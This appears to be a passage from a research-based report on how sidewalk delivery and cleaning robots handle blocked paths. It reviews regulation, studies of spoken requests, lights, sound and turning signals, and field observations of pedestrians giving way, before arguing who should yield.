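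*Restoring Vancouver's Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City* (Maloney, 2026), a motion for a council committee meeting on 18 November 2026, proposed that city staff drop their work on a pilot of food delivery robots. Councillor Maloney's reasons were accessibility barriers, the privatisation of public space and the effect on local jobs. Philadelphia City Council has considered regulation instead. Its bill *Amending Title 12 of The Philadelphia Code* would add a chapter on delivery robots to the traffic code.

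Axios reported that by 2021, ten US states and Washington, D.C., had explicitly allowed the robots on pavements, and that some laws gave them the rights of pedestrians. Legal permission doesn't settle what a robot should do when it meets somebody who can't leave the pavement to go round it.

These rules address different failures. A speed limit makes collisions less harmful but can prolong blocking. A robot clears a 4-metre bottleneck in about 2 seconds at 5 miles per hour and in about 3 seconds at 3 miles per hour. A cap on the number of robots reduces how often people meet one and limits how large a cluster can get. Of these rules, a minimum pavement width would help wheelchair users the most, provided the city measures the space left between the café tables and the bins rather than the width on a plan. None of these rules would keep a robot from waiting on a curb ramp. A city would have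 to prohibit that specifically, and the operator could mark each ramp as a no-stopping zone in the robot's map.

Cities could also ask for better data. Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, according to CBS News, so the company may already have footage of many people having to wait or turn back. A city could require footage from a random sample of trips and have independent observers count everyone the robot met, including those it didn't hinder. The city could then estimate how often the robots hinder people, which it can't do from complaints alone. But more strangers would be watching footage of pedestrians, and people in Chicago already object to the robots partly because of surveillance.

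## Surveys and tests of signals and spoken requests

A robot that can't find a gap can wait, back off, signal what it is about to do, or ask people to move. Waiting is usually the default and is the easiest to program, but at the airport where Brown and colleagues filmed, people couldn't tell whether a stopped robot was giving way. The other options work only if people understand the robot and are willing to cooperate. Researchers have mostly tested whether they do with questionnaires and staged encounters, and less often by watching people who didn't know they were in a study.

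### Asking people to move

Babel, Kraus and Baumann compared polite and pushy requests in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (2021). They tested fifteen strategies in each of two online experiments, one set in a railway station (61 participants) and one in a kitchen at home (93 participants). The station participants imagined they were putting luggage into a locker and blocking a cleaner's way. They watched roughly ten-second videos in which three different robots and a human cleaner came towards the camera. They then read what the cleaner said or did next and chose whether they would move immediately, move, finish with the luggage first, or stay put.

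| Strategy at the station | What the robot said or did | How participants judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Stopped in front of the person | Positive |
| Apology | "I am sorry to bother you. Please clear the way" | Positive |
| Explanation | Asked people to clear the way because it had to clean there | Neutral |
| Appeal to pity | Called itself a poor cleaner who had a job to do | Negative |
| Command | "Step aside!" | Negative |
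| Threat | Said it would otherwise have to call security | Very negative |

Every strategy except the command made people more willing to move than waiting did. When the robot promised to thank people aloud, so that others nearby would notice, 86 percent said they would move without finishing their task. Apologies and thanks worked about as well. When the robot ordered people out of the way and got louder until others noticed, 41 percent said they would move and 11 percent refused. About 20 people judged each strategy, so chance could shift any of these shares by 15 to 20 percentage points. Chance could explain the order of the polite strategies, but the gap between 86 and 41 percent is too large for that.

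Participants found explanations and polite requests as acceptable as waiting, but found no request more acceptable. They said they would respond to a polite request more often than to waiting, which is a good argument for asking. However, most participants were students, and none had real luggage or a train to catch. They also read the request on a screen, where it was clear and obviously meant for them.

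At the station, people's willingness to move correlated with how much power they thought the robot had in the situation. It had no clear relationship with how acceptable they found the robot's behaviour, so someone who steps aside may still object to being asked. In the kitchen, participants were less willing to move the more powerful the robot seemed, and nine said they would respond to the pushier strategies by switching it off. Bystanders in a station can rarely switch a robot off, although one participant proposed pressing the emergency stop.

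Some delivery robots already ask pedestrians to let them pass. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week following such robots in each of two districts of Seoul. The robots sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice saying the words in the title. People consistently made way, while the robots rarely moved to avoid them. Both districts had had the robots for more than a year, so people were probably not responding only to their novelty. But Cheon and Shin give no counts, and people may have moved because the robot was in front of them, regardless of the sound it made.

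### Backing off, and movements with no message

NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes tests of a delivery robot in an airport-like setting, where people or objects blocked its way in four scenarios. The robot escalated from soft beeps and subtle lights to movements meant to clarify the problem, and then to a short displayed message asking people to step aside or move an object. Sound together with text worked best, and the movements added little.

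People were more willing to help when they were in the way than when the robot asked them to move someone else's things. A request might therefore get a robot past two people chatting but not past the wheelie bins that held up the delivery robots in Britain. The laboratory belongs to a company that runs delivery robots, and it gave no sample sizes or percentages, so the size of these effects is unknown.

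The most useful finding, which was unplanned, was that people assumed the robot's movements were meant for them when it was only working out where it was on its map. Similarly, in the laboratory's work on robots waiting for lifts, people often took a small turn or a safety pause as deliberate, and some then reclaimed priority when the robot was trying to go first. This mistake is natural because pedestrians signal to each other with similar small movements.

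People have also misread the movements of other robots. In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), people asked mobile trash barrels questions and took their wobbling for a yes, although bumpy ground had caused it. In *But Where Are You Going?!* (Fraune and Knepper), a warehouse worker saw a robot stop for no apparent reason and concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person. That conclusion could be dangerous, because the stop didn't show whether the robot could detect people. Engineers can't prevent every stray movement, but they could have a robot pull over before it turns on the spot to find its position.

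Backing off makes use of people's tendency to read meaning into movement. At a lift, NAVER LABS Europe had a robot give way by reversing slowly with pulsing blue lights, and claim priority by creeping forward with an alert sound and a directional light. Most participants understood both signals. They considered reversing polite. They thought creeping forward would speed things up, but found it aggressive and justified only in urgent cases. But reversing needs free space behind the robot, and in a crowd somebody may be walking a metre behind it.

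### Making the next move readable

A robot can show which side it will pass on by turning early and further than it needs to. In hallway experiments, Goyal and colleagues found that this made people walk more smoothly. They also measured how long before passing the person and robot settled on courses that would keep their centres at least 0.8 metres apart. The robot's share of the avoidance is an estimate of how much its own changes of velocity contributed.

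| How the robot moved | Settled before passing | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated its turn to the side that was emerging | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Turned early to a side picked at random | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Avoided collisions without signalling | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Made its destination clear | 0.08 s | 9% |

At the speeds in this experiment, 1.63 seconds corresponds to about 2.3 metres of approach and 0.28 seconds to 0.4 metres. In 69 percent of all encounters, the person and the robot passed on the customary side. The robot that picked a side at random went against this custom about half the time, yet its encounters were settled much earlier than those of the robot that gave no signal. Making the side clear early seems to matter more than picking the customary one, at least when one person meets one robot.

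In a crowded hall, the robot may have no room for an exaggerated turn, and people further back can't see it because others block their view. Even with the best version, the pedestrian did more than three quarters of the avoiding, perhaps partly because the robot's top speed was 0.33 m/s.

Lights take up no floor space, but people have to know what they mean. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a hallway test in which the robot turned only when it was 2.75 metres from the person. This was too late for people to react to the movement, so they had to rely on the robot's LED turn signals, which they couldn't understand. *Familiar Acoustic Cues for Legible Service Robots* cites a study in which a brief demonstration was enough to make such signals clear. Regular commuters might learn the signals in the same way, by watching the robot turn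 from a distance, but a traveller who has just landed won't have had the chance.

*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compared lights with a small humanoid robot that sat on top of a wheeled one and could speak, point and turn its head. Ninety-seven people judged videos online, and 139 visitors to a Munich museum watched the robot in person. For each message, they chose from six possible meanings.

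| Message | Understood with lights | Understood with the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is about to turn | 33% | 77% |
| The robot wants attention | 39% | 85% |
| Something has gone wrong | 77% | 91% |

These figures combine the online and museum answers. Red lights did fairly well because people already associate red with faults. The turn signal imitated a car's indicator, with a yellow light sweeping along the strip, but most people didn't recognise it on a robot. A red light is of limited use to a stuck robot, since it shows that there is a problem but not whether people should step aside, wait or walk past.

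People chose the right meaning 65 percent of the time online but only 35 percent of the time in the museum, and the drop was largest for the lights. The museum was still an easy setting, because the researchers had screened off the area and the visitors were standing there to watch the robot. In a busy station, bodies and suitcases would often hide a strip of lights near the floor. Schreiter and colleagues count lights projected onto the floor among the same simple, abstract cues. A projected arrow could show the robot's path directly, but in a dense crowd people's feet would cover much of the floor it needs.

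A tall signal would make a low robot easier to notice. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) used a 60-centimetre robot with a moving flagpole. The flagpole waved to get attention, rotated to show that the robot was looking for help, and nodded towards a particular person. Unlike a light visible from all sides, a nod can single out one person.

Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, which is presumably why it helped in the Naver tests, but it also reaches everyone else. In the open air, a sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a beep just loud enough for someone 4 metres away is 12 decibels louder, or more than twice as loud to the ear, for someone 1 metre away. At 0.3 people per square metre, about 15 people are within 4 metres of the robot, and a beep doesn't show which of them should move. Making it louder may also backfire, judging by the 41 percent who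 said they would move for the cleaning robot that shouted and drew attention to them.

Speech is the most specific signal. When Schreiter and colleagues had the humanoid look and point at an obstacle in its way without speaking, 28 percent of people understood that something was wrong, compared with 54 percent when it also asked them to clear the way. With red lights, 77 percent understood, although the lights conveyed no request. But speech is slow, and the Seoul robots' request takes about 3 seconds, in which time a robot and a pedestrian closing at 2 m/s get 6 metres nearer to each other. Many people in an airport won't understand the language, and "turning left" is ambiguous to somebody facing the robot, because their left is the robot's right.

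Timing also matters. In part of the ACME dataset, human operators could make their robots say one of three stock phrases, such as "Excuse me", when they thought it made sense. Marpally and colleagues recorded what each robot said and when, and a planner might learn from these recordings when a person would speak and when they would wait.

### When people give way, and what they think of it

*Perceived Appropriateness* (Zhou, 2025) describes a robot that steered round parked bicycles but ignored people, stopping only if someone was within half a metre in front of it. The robot drove at 1 m/s around a former navy base in Amsterdam that is now open to the public. An operator steered it by remote control from up to 10 metres away and tried not to look involved. Over more than 30 hours, observers recorded 427 encounters in which the robot and a person would have collided if neither had changed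 speed or direction.

Pedestrians gave way in 97 percent of the 427 encounters, usually well in advance. The robot had to make 13 emergency stops, 5 of them in the 14 encounters with people who were standing still and 8 in the other 413. Fourteen is a small sample, but the difference is very large. It also makes sense, because a walker can avoid a robot by drifting slightly to one side, while someone standing still has to interrupt what they are doing. Cleaning robots often meet people standing in queues and outside toilets.

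The researchers also interviewed 60 people in 32 groups right after they encountered the robot. Most were positive about it, and discomfort initially came up in only five interviews. When interviewers asked directly whether the robot should change its behaviour, people were more critical, particularly on paths about 1.5 metres wide. People on wide paths were more likely to think its behaviour was fine. Researchers who ask only how much people liked a robot could easily miss these criticisms.

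People who felt strongly that the robot should adapt moved aside early about as often as those who saw no need for it to change. In the first group, 9 of 12 had moved early or very early, compared with 4 of 5 in the second. An operator with only the robot's log would see the same smooth passage in both cases. The groups are small and the interviewers didn't choose people at random, but the result agrees with the station experiment, where willingness to move and acceptance were also unrelated.

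Surveys can also fail to detect an effect on how people walk. In the second hallway experiment, participants answered questions on a phone about a recording while they walked. They settled encounters 2.35 seconds before passing when the robot exaggerated its turn and 0.81 seconds before when it gave no signal, but rated the two robots about equally. Even the attentive participants in the first experiment gave similar answers when Goyal and colleagues asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go. This may be because the question was about the robot's destination, not the side on which it would pass.

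The opposite mismatch can also occur. In a mall corridor study by Shiomi and colleagues, people felt less obstructed by the robot that turned early but walked no faster.

In a later study, Zhou asked people what a robot should do after behaving inappropriately in a narrow space. They strongly preferred it to move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong. Moving aside matters most, because a robot that only stops is still in the way. To respond at the right moment, the robot would have to detect that somebody objects. Software that used only movement data was correct 63 percent of the time. Adding its estimates of people's emotions and attention raised this to 68 percent, while using what participants reported about themselves raised it to 79 percent. A robot in a station would have only its own estimates, so it would often be wrong. It could avoid much of the problem by pulling over on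 narrow paths before anyone gets annoyed.

### Who should give way

One answer is that a robot doing useful work may ask people to move, just as cleaning staff do. The public benefits from a clean station, and stepping aside usually takes a second or two. Participants in the station experiment thought the industrial cleaning robot had as much authority as the human cleaner. A robot that never asks may also cause more trouble than one that does. If it waits in a doorway for 30 seconds while someone passes every 3 seconds, ten people have to squeeze past it. Asking one person to move might have let it leave at once.

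The case for having a robot ask people to move is strongest when it is helping somebody who needs to get through. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) studied blind people walking with a guide robot. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots*, six participants used it over three weeks in a Tokyo museum with crowded spaces and blocked paths, and they increasingly preferred the robot to ask people to move. Several said they would be uncomfortable asking strangers for help if the heavy robot got stuck, so a request from the robot may spare its user embarrassment. In *Beyond Omakase* (2025), one blind participant thought a simple alert would be enough for one or two people, and others wanted to say "Excuse me" themselves.

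The opposing view is that a company's robot should always give way. The company saves on wages or delivery costs, while pedestrians who never agreed to the arrangement get nothing for moving aside. Cheon and Shin describe this as a courtesy that people continually grant the robots. A pedestrian who asks to get past will later make room for someone else, but the robots in Seoul rarely made room in return. The person asked may also be unable to move, however polite the request. Even Babel and colleagues, who favour assertive robots, advise that a robot in a crowded place should first check whether the person has the space, time and physical ability to comply.

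In focus groups with 24 warehouse workers, Fraune and Knepper found that the workers wanted priority to go to whoever has the heaviest load, the most restricted view or the least mobility. The workers already follow this rule with each other, so someone carrying nothing makes room for someone pushing a cart. In public, the rule would make a delivery robot yield to a wheelchair user, a parent with a pram or a traveller with three suitcases, but it might let a heavy floor-scrubbing robot ask a commuter carrying nothing to step aside.

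In Amsterdam, people with prams gave the robot less space and looked at it for longer than others did, which the observers took to mean that they expected it to yield. The operator was supposed to ignore everyone, but unintentionally gave way all three times the robot met somebody carrying big boxes.

The rule is easier to justify among colleagues, who are paid to be there and whose favours even out over a shift. Strangers who meet a robot once get nothing back. In public, the robot should therefore first try options that don't inconvenience others, such as turning early or pulling over. It should ask only people who can easily move, and only when staying put would obstruct more people than the request does. Some people would still say that a food delivery company shouldn't ask at all, and experiments can't refute that objection.
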